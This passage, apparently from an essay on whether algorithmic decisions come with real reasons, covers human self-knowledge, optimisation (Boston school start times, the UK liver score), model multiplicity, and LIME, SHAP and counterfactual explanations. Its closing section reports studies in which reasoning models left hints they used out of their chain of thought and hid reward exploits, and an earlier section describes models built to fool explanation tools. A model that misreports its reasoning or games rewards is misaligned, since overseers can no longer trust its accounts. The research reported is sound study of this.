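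The record is weaker evidence if the officer has discretion. She could have disliked the applicant in the first minute and spent the rest of the hour looking for reasons to justify it. The stocking and face experiments don't show how often this happens. A researcher could investigate it by sending many officers files that differed only in the applicant's name or photograph and comparing their decisions.

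Institutions also make up for some of what individuals don't know about themselves. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure has objected to the equal opacity argument on this ground, since judges, for example, work under shared norms and other people check their work. Zerilli and colleagues answer that appeals are limited and that committees don't guarantee good reasons. They support the second point with the photocopier study, but its effect was small and hasn't been replicated, so it is weak evidence about committees.

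So the first premise is true of some decisions, and people are clearly worse at knowing their reasons than they think. But nobody has shown that officials are usually mistaken about their reasons for carefully documented decisions.

### Peters on reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, named the equal opacity argument and rejected it, although he granted that people sometimes invent their reasons. He objected that a stated reason is a commitment about the future as well as a report about the past, and that the argument accounts only for the report.

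When a doctor says she prescribed a drug because the patient had a fever and a headache, other people expect her to treat similar symptoms similarly, and they will criticise her if she doesn't. People learn from childhood to match their actions to their words, because it makes them easier to live and work with. Philosophers call this process "mindshaping". The reason she gave starts to influence what she does, so even if it was a guess about her first prescription, it becomes an increasingly accurate guide to later ones.

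Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated political statements, and the experimenters then misled some of them into thinking they had taken the opposite view. Many did not notice and defended that view. A week later, their attitudes still differed from their original ones, especially if they had given reasons.

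This is evidence that people stick to a choice they have defended. Peters makes the stronger claim that they also stick to the reason they gave. To test that, an experimenter would have to show new pairs of faces to the man who said he liked big eyes and see whether he chose faces with big eyes more often than before.

The contrast with AI is clearest for programs that explain a separate, opaque model. Peters imagines a model that relies on ethnicity to predict who will reoffend. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explaining program wrongly identifies age as the factor. The program has no effect on the model, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A human official who wrongly gave age as the reason could begin to rely on it. Peters worries that people who read an explanation in the style of a human reason will assume it carries a similar commitment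 to act on that reason, and will trust the system more than they should.

Peters adds that an expert's unconscious judgement may have begun as conscious reasoning. A doctor learns the reasons for a diagnosis as a student, applies them for years and eventually recognises the disease at once, perhaps after forgetting the reasons. A trained model, by contrast, finds patterns in data without ever having weighed reasons. But people absorb prejudices the same way experts acquire such judgement, as he acknowledges, so a hunch deserves more confidence only if we know something about the training behind it.

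### An employer who cites lack of experience

Frederick Schauer argues that a reason is broader than the decision it supports. If so, whoever gives a reason is committed by it, at least provisionally, in other cases too. Suppose a hotel manager rejects a receptionist and tells her that her two years' experience is too little. A month later the manager hires a man with fourteen months' experience. The stated reason committed the manager to counting short experience against applicants, though not to rejecting everyone with less than two years. If the man speaks four languages and the hotel has many foreign guests, the manager can keep the first reason and add another. If the manager can't name any advantage he had, either the policy has changed or experience did not decide the first case. The rejected receptionist can now use the stated reason to challenge the manager, which she couldn't have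 done if the manager had given none. One motive for giving no reasons, as Lord Mansfield advised a colonial governor to do, is to avoid such challenges.

Suppose the manager had really rejected the woman because of her accent. Embarrassed by the complaint, the manager gives experience more weight from then on. Her stated reason becomes true of her later decisions, as Peters predicts, but remains false of the first. Peters accepts that a commitment can't change the past. His argument is therefore more useful to future applicants, who want to know what the hotel looks for, than to a woman appealing against her rejection. Even future applicants are not entirely safe, because the manager could still hold accents against them while giving experience more weight.

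The mechanism also works only if somebody notices when a person's decisions don't match their stated reasons. Peters infers that people's stated reasons are mostly reliable partly because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. But they could be rare because inconsistencies go unnoticed. Friends notice when someone contradicts himself at dinner, but 200 people rejected for a receptionist job are strangers who seldom compare letters.

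### Arguments for a stricter standard for machines

Peters argues that people's reasons are sometimes better than a machine's. Other critics of Zerilli and colleagues think we should hold machines to a higher standard than people even when both are equally opaque.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose of the aircraft down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Investigators most needed to know that the design let the system depend on a single sensor, which was faulty, and that explanation leaves this out. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we can often get design-level explanations for algorithms but rarely for brains. We can also redesign an algorithm, which makes us more responsible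 for what it does than for what another person does. So by default we should hold algorithms to a higher standard, though the drawbacks of doing so could sometimes outweigh these reasons.

The crash shows that reasons in everyday language are sometimes not enough. But the aircraft's nose was controlled by ordinary software whose rules people had written, so the crash does not show that engineers can explain a deep neural network in the same way.

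Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about deep neural networks. They imagine one that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixels, using a feature that, among other things, multiplies the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's. No ordinary word describes that feature, so we can't say what the network "believes" about dogs, and the third premise of the equal opacity argument fails for it. A simpler program could approximate the feature in words, but nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful. They conclude that for these systems we have to rely on explanations of the design instead.

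The objection to the third premise is good, though it is stronger for pixels than for a lender's data, where the inputs at least have names like "income". Their conclusion is less helpful to the person the decision is about. If the network is as opaque as they suppose, a description of its layers and training will not tell her why it refused her, and a regulator might reasonably decide that the lender should not use it. They also mention, but don't develop, the point that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. We could require a company to hand over every calculation its model made about an applicant, but we would not scan a juror's brain to find the reasons for a verdict.

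Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI is at least as transparent as people but still thinks we should ask more of it. He argues that human brains evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we know roughly what their hidden processes can lead to, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ greatly from one another. His most dramatic example is that an AI might pursue its instructions in some strange way that destroys humanity, which no human official would do by following a hunch. His more ordinary example is discrimination. An auditor knows to check whether loan officers treat women or foreigners worse, but a model could disadvantage people through a combination of facts that no officer would have thought of using.

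Hill probably overstates how safe and uniform human judgement is, since it can be predictable and still racist. But he identifies a relevant difference between people and AI that does not depend on AI being a machine. He says the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and that we had observed for a long time. On his view, a lender that replaces its model every few months should have to explain more than a lender that has used the same audited model for ten years.

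### Whether a language model's reason binds it

Peters was writing about programs that explain another model's decision after it has been made. A language model can write its reasons before its decision, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next word. Its stated reasons can therefore affect what it does next, at least within one conversation.

Suppose a loan officer uses a language model to assess applications, and it recommends refusing a woman because she has been in her job for only eight months. If the officer pastes the next file into the same conversation, the stated reason is still in the text the model processes and may influence the result. If the officer opens a new conversation, as companies normally do for each customer, that text is gone, and writing it did not change the model's parameters. The model may still treat short employment the same way,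 but because of a tendency already in its parameters, not because it gave that reason earlier.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its other answers. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanations were poor guides, and the more plausible ones were no better. The models tested, including GPT-4, were much weaker than those of 2026. The experiment also measured only consistency, and a model could be perfectly consistent without its stated reasons having any effect on its answers.

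The lender could measure commitment by giving the model 1,000 new files from people with short employment, once with its earlier reason included and once without. If the model counts short employment against 700 of them either way, stating the reason made no difference. If the number rises to 900 when the reason is included, the reason affects the model's decisions, but only while the lender keeps showing it. This test can't show whether the reason actually caused the first refusal.

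The lender can also make the commitment itself by storing every reason it sends to an applicant, searching later decisions for conflicts and having an officer resolve them. Like the hotel manager, the company would then have a record of what it had said and someone to answer for the difference when it lent to a man who had been in his job for six months.

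## Why a decision reached by optimisation comes without reasons

The hotel manager who rejected a receptionist had a reason, even if it was not the one she gave. A program that reaches a decision by optimisation may not have acted on any reason. It searches for the option that scores best on a formula, called an objective function, and returns the best one it finds.

AI systems use optimisation both to find decisions and to train models. A school district can write a formula that scores timetables and have a program find the one with the best score. Because people chose the formula, they can say what makes one timetable better than another, though they may struggle to say why a particular school ended up with an early start. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on past records, which produces a rule that nobody wrote.

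### Three schools and their buses

A district has three schools, A, B and C, which need 10, 8 and 6 buses. Each school can start early or late. A bus can serve one early school and then one late school, so the district needs only enough buses for the busier of the two start times. If only A starts early, for example, 10 buses run early and 14 run late, so the district needs 14.

The district counts each bus as 10 points. It also counts an early start as a cost to families, of 50 points for A, 45 for B and 40 for C. There are eight possible timetables, and the program looks for the lowest total:

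| Schools that start early | Buses | Cost of buses | Cost to families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 14 | 140 | 50 | **190** |
| B | 16 | 160 | 45 | 205 |
| C | 18 | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| B and C | 14 | 140 | 85 | 225 |
| None | 24 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| A and C | 16 | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| A and B | 18 | 180 | 95 | 275 |
| All three | 24 | 240 | 135 | 375 |

So A starts early, although its families mind most. When a mother at A asks why, the district tells her that this timetable scored best. That is true, but the district could say the same to parents at B and C about their late starts, and it would have said the same to her if A had started late. The program worked out the totals and kept the timetable with the smallest, and no step in that calculation corresponds to thinking that A ought to start early.

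Suppose C grows and needs 12 buses. Making only C early now carries a penalty of 220 points, compared with 250 for making only A early, so C starts early and A goes back to starting late. A still has the same pupils and buses, and its families object just as much. Part of the reason for A's early start was therefore the size of another school, though the mother was looking for a fact about her own.

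The district would be wrong to tell her that the school with the most buses starts early, although that fits both cases, since A was the largest school at first and C is the largest after it grows. Suppose instead that C stays at 6 buses and a small fourth school opens, which needs 4 buses and whose families also count an early start as 40 points. The plan with the fewest points now makes B and C early, at 225 points against 230 for making only A early, so A starts late even though it is the largest school. If a reason commits whoever gives it to a principle, as Schauer argues, the district would have committed itself to a principle that it never followed.

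### Reasons the district can still give

The district can publish its objective and the weights in it. An early start at A counts for 50 points and each bus for 10, so the district treats the early start as being as bad as running five more buses. Starting A early saves ten buses, reducing the fleet from 24 to 14. A parent can understand that and argue with it. If she says 50 points is too low, the district can tell her that B would start early instead only if the figure were more than 65. If a bus counted for less than 5 points, no school would start early. People chose these weights, so she can ask them to defend their choice, and the defence would be a justification of the policy as a whole.

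She can also ask how much worse the plan would be if it left her school, A, alone. The next best plan starts B early instead and scores 205 points, which is 15 points worse, or the equivalent of a bus and a half. This is probably the most useful figure for a parent because it is about her school. But the district can't use such figures to promise every school an exemption. Exempting A adds 15 points and exempting B or C adds none, since they start late anyway, but exempting all three adds 50.

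Sometimes a limit explains the result. Suppose only nine drivers can start work early enough. A needs ten, so the best plan still available is to make B early, at 205 points. The limit is "binding", which means the district could do better without it. Parents at B can act on this explanation, since the district might hire another driver.

A shadow price is the improvement in the best possible score from relaxing a limit by one unit. A tenth early driver would reduce the score from 205 points to 190, an improvement of 15 points, so the shadow price is 15. An eleventh would bring no further improvement, because the best plan needs only ten. Economists usually apply the idea to quantities that can change gradually, such as hours or money, where the shadow price is a rate of improvement.

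Suppose the district has 10 hours of staff time a day for after-school clubs at two sites. An hour provides 30 places at the north site and 20 at the south, but the north hall is free for only 6 hours. If the district uses *x* hours in the north and *y* in the south, it wants to make 30*x* + 20*y* as large as possible, while *x* + *y* is at most 10 and *x* is at most 6. The best plan is 6 hours in the north and 4 in the south, which provides 260 places. Another hour of staff time would go to the south, so the shadow price of staff time is 20 places. Another hour in the north hall would let the district move an hour of staff time from south to north, so the shadow price of time in that hall is 10 places.

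These prices also prove that no plan does better:

30*x* + 20*y* = 20(*x* + *y*) + 10*x* ≤ 20 × 10 + 10 × 6 = 260.

An auditor can check that line in a minute without trusting the program or running it again. In larger problems where the objective and all the limits are sums like these, shadow prices provide a similar proof.

School timetables need a different sort of proof, because each school must have one start time or the other, not a mix of the two. The program can rule out many plans together. However the district divides the three schools, at least 14 buses have to run at one of the two times, so any plan that makes A early totals at least 140 + 50 = 190 points. That covers four of the eight plans, and the other four each total 205 or more. A big city needs such shortcuts, because 125 schools with two possible start times have 2<sup>125</sup> possible timetables, or about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>.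 Even with shortcuts, a program may have to stop before it finishes, and then it can prove only that no timetable's total is, say, more than 2% lower than that of the one it found.

Shadow prices and proofs are mostly useful to auditors. A proof can dispel the suspicion that an official gave a friend's school a better time and left everyone else worse off. But it won't satisfy a mother who thinks the district forgot to count the cost of child care, because the objective is one of the proof's assumptions.

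### Boston's start times in 2017

In the winter of 2016, Boston's public schools launched a competition for a better way to plan bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns a vehicle to each route. The algorithm helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. The district had also wanted the competition to help it change school start times.

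GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that Boston's plan for new start times was meant to let high school students sleep longer, and that officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transport costs. Officials also wanted to spread early starts more evenly between racial groups. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that the city's School Committee approved the change unanimously in December 2017. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times and that some younger children would start at 7:15.

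The superintendent, Tommy Chang, did give parents reasons. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) describes him telling a mostly white group that people had often complained about the district's spending on transport, and that the district could not make a meaningful change without affecting most schools. He also said the old start times favoured white children. Only 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the algorithm's timetable, just under half of every group would start that early.

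These reasons supported the timetable as a whole but did not explain why one child's school had to open at 7:15 when others did not. The racial figures were also a weaker defence than they seem, because the plan equalised the shares of children with early starts by raising the share in every group. Among black children, it would have risen from 31% to nearly half. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. Even when the shares are equal, early starts can be a heavier burden on parents who have less control over their working hours or can't afford child care.

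Other parents complained about problems that the plan seemed to neglect. Some schools would start and finish about two hours earlier, so families would have to pay for more after-school care. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, a father named Seth Davis says that sending his daughter home at 2 o'clock would have made it very hard for his wife to return to work. The parents' group QUEST quoted a newspaper column that blamed the district for relying on a computer algorithm instead of respectfully involving parents in the planning. The algorithm could account only for the factors it was given, so the district would have needed to consult families before running it.

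The district could also have given a more specific answer to each school that had to change its start time, by running the program again with that school's old time fixed and publishing the extra cost. Parents would have had a strong case for keeping the old time if it added only half the cost of a bus, and would at least have known why the district refused if it added the cost of twenty.

Superintendent Chang cancelled the plan on 22 December. In a letter to families, quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), he maintained that the new schedule would have supported academic success, but said he was withdrawing it because it caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He promised wider consultation. The city kept the existing times, which he said still contained "institutional inequities".

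### Britain's score for donated livers

Boston could return to its old timetable, but when a hospital has one donated liver, only one patient on the waiting list can receive it. Britain has used both kinds of optimisation to make this choice since 2018. Statisticians fitted formulas to past patients' records to predict survival. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores the patients with these formulas and offers the liver to the one with the highest score. The scheme covers adult patients and livers from donors who died of brain injuries, which make up about half of all donated livers.

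The Transplant Benefit Score is the number of extra days of life a patient is expected to gain from a particular liver over the next five years. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, says in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that the scheme should increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

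The body could have chosen another objective. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three that it considered: need, which favours the patient likely to die soonest; utility, which favours the one likely to live longest after a transplant; and benefit, which favours the one who gains most. Suppose three patients are waiting:

| | Predicted days without a transplant | Predicted days with a transplant | Days gained |
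|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 60 | 1,000 | 940 |
| **Ben** | 1,200 | 1,700 | 500 |
| **Cara** | 200 | 1,500 | 1,300 |

Ann would get the liver if the scheme went by need, Ben if it went by utility and Cara if it went by benefit. The British scheme uses benefit, so Cara gets it. If Ann asks why she didn't, the informative answer is that officials decided, by their own judgement rather than by calculation, to put benefit ahead of need.

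The five-year limit matters just as much. Suppose the formulas predict that a woman of 65 will live 260 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, and a woman of 35 will live 860 days without and 1,570 with. These figures are close to the median predictions for older and younger patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit. The older woman scores 1,340 and the younger woman 710. Even if the younger woman could expect to live another 40 years with a new liver, only the first five would count towards her score.

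Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, attribute the five-year limit to the developers not having longer follow-up data readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015 that the limit would understate the benefit to the young. It also makes predicted survival after a transplant about four and a half years for everybody, so the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without one. In the example, predicted survival without a transplant accounts for 600 of the 630 points between the two women. A doctor who told the younger woman that the older one would benefit more would be giving the official reason, but it would be true only of the next five years.

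Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident, according to a 2023 Financial Times investigation retold by Narayanan and colleagues. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how the score treated younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that people can understand how such a system behaves without following its internal workings. Meredith's case supports this conclusion, since she could object to the treatment of young patients without knowing the formulas.

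The scheme may still be better than the one it replaced. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60, but NHS Blood and Transplant said the system was saving lives. Deaths on the waiting list did fall after 2018. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than its predecessor, but suspect that this is because it measures need better or because it shares livers nationally instead of by region, as the old scheme did. None of this tells a younger patient why the years after the fifth don't count.

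NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, complained that the weights in the score were unclear and asked for independent review of the calculation and for the score to take quality of life into account. PSC Support represents people with a chronic bile duct disease, many of whom fall ill young. Its *NLOS* responded in September 2025 to a draft of the review's report. By its account, the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with age no longer counting as an unadjusted factor. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores, which would give every patient what Meredith had found by accident. The charity complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

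The committee had finished its review by December 2025, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*, and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead its implementation. Rowe had already criticised the score in a letter to *The Lancet*. The letter, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), argued that transparent algorithms let patients and doctors understand the basis for a decision.

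### Training and the rule that nobody chose

That letter was about a fault in the fitted formulas, which predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. The score therefore ranked cancer patients as less urgent, and for most of its first three years they rarely received livers under it. Nobody had chosen this result. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers had used separate records for patients with and without cancer, and that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age.

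A loan model gets its rule in much the same way. For each past borrower *i*, let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and let *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*; *θ*) be the model's prediction from that borrower's details, *x<sub>i</sub>*, when its parameters are *θ*. Training looks for parameters that make the average squared error small:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*; *θ*))<sup>2</sup>.

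Suppose the weight on time in the current job ends up at 0.30, and an applicant asks why her short employment counted so heavily. The only reason training provides is that this weight, together with all the others, made the errors small. This is the same reason as "it scored highest", and it is about thousands of strangers. If a few hundred more of them had repaid their loans, the weight would be different and she might have been approved with the same application. School A's families were in the same position when C grew.

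A pattern in the records can be real and still be a bad reason for a decision. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of complications. These patients did have fewer complications in the records, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn the care that protected them. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

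Readable formulas make such mistakes easier to find, but people can still miss them. The liver score uses ordinary regression formulas, so simple that one reader of Narayanan and colleagues' essay objected to calling them AI, yet the cancer fault lasted for years. Each formula looked reasonable by itself, and the problem appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through both.

People can also replace a fitted weight with one they have chosen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that officials updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in committee, they set the weight for already being in hospital to zero, even though the factor was statistically significant. From then on, a patient could ask the committee why being in hospital didn't count. Before that, nobody had chosen the weight, so the only answer was that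 it fitted the data.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many different rules often fit the records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Starting training from different random parameters, or reading the records in a different order, can produce a different model with the same accuracy.

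Suppose the finance company trains two models, and each makes wrong predictions for 10% of past borrowers. If both are wrong on the same 6%, each is also wrong on another 4% that the other gets right, so their predictions differ for 8% of borrowers. Among 10,000 similar applicants, the results for 800 would depend on which model the company happens to use.

The woman who wanted $71,000 might be one of them. The company could truthfully say that its model refused her because the loan was too large for her income. But it might have no reason for using that model rather than the one that would have approved her. If a random number at the start of training made the difference, a complete account of why she was refused would include that number, which counts neither for nor against lending to her.

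Applicants have always depended on chance, since some loan officers are stricter than others, but the company can far more easily see when a decision depends on which model it uses. It can run both models on every file and send the disagreements to a loan officer. If one of the equally accurate models is a scorecard that anyone can read, the company also loses the common excuse that it needs the opaque one for accuracy.

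### Targets that stand in for what matters

Two models can make the same prediction for every applicant and both be predicting the wrong thing. The finance company wants to know whether the woman can repay over 480 months. It can't wait 40 years for training records, so it might count a past loan as bad if the borrower missed three payments in the first 24 months, which is 5% of the term. A model trained on this target could lead the company to refuse people who are likely to have a difficult first year, perhaps because they have just had a baby, even if they would repay the whole loan.

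Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target, which is what a model predicts, and the construct, which is what people want to know. They think it occurs almost everywhere, because people can rarely measure what matters directly. The liver score uses five years as a stand-in for a lifetime. An American program that selected patients for extra care predicted the cost of their treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill the black patients were.

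Institutions tend to publish a system's inputs but say much less about its target. Official descriptions of the liver score emphasised its list of patient and donor characteristics, but nobody could have guessed from that list how much the five-year target would disadvantage young patients. A lender could tell applicants its target in one sentence. An applicant who learns that "high risk" means three missed payments within two years can argue, without any mathematics, that her savings would cover them.

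### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Although training doesn't produce reasons, it may produce knowledge that people can turn into reasons. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting from AlphaZero chess concepts that human players did not already have. The researchers gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

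So people can learn some of what a trained system has learned, even when nobody programmed it in. But the sample was only four people, and they were among the few players in the world best able to learn such ideas. New ideas are also easier to check in chess than in lending. A grandmaster can play out a position and see whether the idea works, while a loan officer who learned a new concept of risk might wait years for the result. A loan applicant would probably need an expert to study the model for her.

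A grandmaster who has learned a concept from AlphaZero can give a good reason for a move that the system also chose. Even if that reason explains why the move is strong, it might not be what led AlphaZero to choose it.

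## Whether the reasons given afterwards are the real ones

A lender's stated reason for refusing a loan may not be the one behind the decision, just as a grandmaster's stated reason for a chess move may not be. The lender may use one program to decide and another to explain, or ask a language model why it recommended a refusal. The explanation is unfaithful if it names something that made no difference to the decision or leaves out something that did. People's accounts of their own decisions can fail in both ways too.

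### Fitting a simple formula around one decision

A method of explanation is easiest to judge on a rule we already understand. Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income by her years in her current job, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and approves anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with an income of 2 and 6 years in her job scores 12, so the lender refuses her. Now suppose an engineer has to explain the refusal without seeing the rule. He can enter any income and number of years into the lender's program and read the score, but he doesn't know that the program multiplies them.

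He could use LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It works in four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the applicant, such as one with an income of 2.3 and 5.8 years in the job.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give the most weight to the copies that are closest to the real applicant.
4. Find the weighted sum of the factors that best fits those scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

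For this applicant, the fitted formula is roughly 12 + 6 × (income − 2) + 2 × (years − 6). An extra point of income would add 6 to her score, and an extra year would add 2. Both figures are correct under the real rule.

The woman's two weights are correct only for her. A man with an income of 8 and 3 years in his job scores 24, and the lender refuses him too. For him, a point of income adds 3 and a year adds 8. The woman's formula would give him 42 points, enough for approval. Babic and colleagues make this objection with two applicants called Steve and Stacey, and point out that a straight line touching a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. They conclude that LIME only rationalises a decision. That is too harsh here, because the woman's weights correctly describe what would happen if her details changed a little. They would be a rationalisation if the lender presented them as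 its rule.

LIME is less dependable when a model's output changes abruptly. If the lender refused everyone with an income below 3, copies with incomes between 1.5 and 2.5 would all be refused, and income would seem to have made no difference to the woman's refusal. It would seem to have mattered a great deal if the copies had incomes up to 5. The explanation therefore depends partly on how far the engineer lets the copies stray.

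### Dividing a score between its factors

Another common method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work in the early 1950s on how to share the gains from a joint effort. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, it costs $10, and Bob adds another $10 by joining her. If Bob calls it, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50, which together cover the full $20 fare.

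In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted this idea to explain models, in a method called SHAP. The factors take the place of the passengers. The program starts with a comparison applicant, replaces that person's details one at a time with the real applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order.

Suppose the comparison is with an average applicant, who has an income of 5, has been in the job for 5 years and scores 25. If the program replaces income first, the score falls by 15 to 10, and replacing the years then raises it by 2 to 12. If it replaces the years first, the score rises by 5 to 30, and replacing income then lowers it by 18 to 12. Income therefore gets a Shapley value of −16.5, the average of −15 and −18, and years get +3.5. The two values add up to −13, the difference between the two applicants'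 scores.

The lender could instead compare her with a typical approved applicant, who has an income of 5 and 10 years in the job:

| Compared with | That applicant's score | Value for income | Value for years | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An average applicant (5 and 5)** | 25 | −16.5 | +3.5 | 12 |
| **A typical approved applicant (5 and 10)** | 50 | −24 | −14 | 12 |

Her six years in her job count for her in the first account and against her in the second, though both describe the same rule and get the arithmetic right. A lender that writes "your time in your job counted in your favour" has not said whom it compared the applicant with. An American lender may likewise choose whether to compare an applicant with everybody or only with those who barely passed.

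She cannot learn from either value what would happen if she stayed in her job for another year. It would add 2 points, but if she reads that her years already count in her favour, she might conclude that she has enough. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for many kinds of model, SHAP and a family of similar methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how an output would respond to a change in one factor. Changing the factor and running the model again is often a better way to find out.

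A dishonest lender could also manipulate the explanation. LIME and SHAP both feed the model altered copies of an applicant's record, and many of these copies don't resemble any real person. Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real people's records but switched to a harmless rule for the artificial copies (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2020). The explanations then often ranked the harmless factor first. An honest lender's model could also behave oddly on unrealistic copies, because its training records contained nobody like them.

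### The change that would have been enough

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for the nearest set of details that the model would approve. With 6 years in her job, the woman needed an income of about 4.2, because 25 divided by 6 is 4.17. At her actual income, no permitted number of years would have been enough, since even the maximum of 10 would have given her only 20 points.

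If both factors can change, there are endless other answers. With 10 years in the job, she would need an income of 2.5. If a point of income and a year in the job count as equally large changes, and the program measures distance in a straight line, the nearest approved applicant has an income of about 3.65 and 6.85 years in the job. All of these answers are true, so the lender has to choose one, and its choice affects whether she thinks she should look for a raise or wait.

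A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. Suppose the woman can reach an income of 4.2 only by moving to another employer. Her years in her current job would then fall to 0, which would lower her score. The counterfactual holds only if her income changes and everything else stays the same. Even if she reached 4.2 in the same job, the lender might have trained a new model by then, and the counterfactual might no longer hold.

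Counterfactuals come from running the actual model, so they are less likely than a fitted formula to misdescribe it. But they show only a few points on the boundary between refusal and approval, and the applicant has to guess the rest. Someone who learned only that an income of 4.2 would have been enough could easily think the lender required at least 4.2 from every applicant.

### Rudin's case for readable models

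In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make serious decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, a lender could use the explanation to make decisions and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some applicants. If it matches the model's decisions 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision the model did not make, and applicants cannot tell whether this has happened to them.

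Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or age. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting who will be arrested again, which uses only age, sex and previous offences. She and her colleagues wrote the program that found it. On records from Florida, the list predicted about as well as COMPAS, the secret program that the judge consulted before he sentenced Eric Loomis. The list may still be unfair, since it treats young men worse than young women, but a defendant can see this and object.

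The lender's rule of multiplying income by years is readable. If the lender printed it in the refusal letter, the woman could work out every figure in the previous paragraphs herself. She would also see that there is no single answer to whether her six years counted against her, because the rule multiplies years by income. A readable model doesn't remove that difficulty, but she would no longer have to accept the lender's choice of comparison.

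Babic and colleagues agree that readable models are good where people can build them, but add that one as accurate as a complex model can be hard to find and sometimes may not exist, especially for images or text. Readability also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault, as the liver score showed. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for a lender with a table of incomes and repayments than for one that wants a system to read bank statements and letters from employers. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does, but language models can write reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences, which scoring models cannot.

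### Hints that models used without mentioning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender could keep this text as a record of how the model reached its recommendation. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such a record mentions what influenced the answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

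The reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so reasoning that looks thorough is not more likely to be complete. Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers, but this only modestly increased how often the models mentioned the hints before the gains levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit a hint for a higher reward, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

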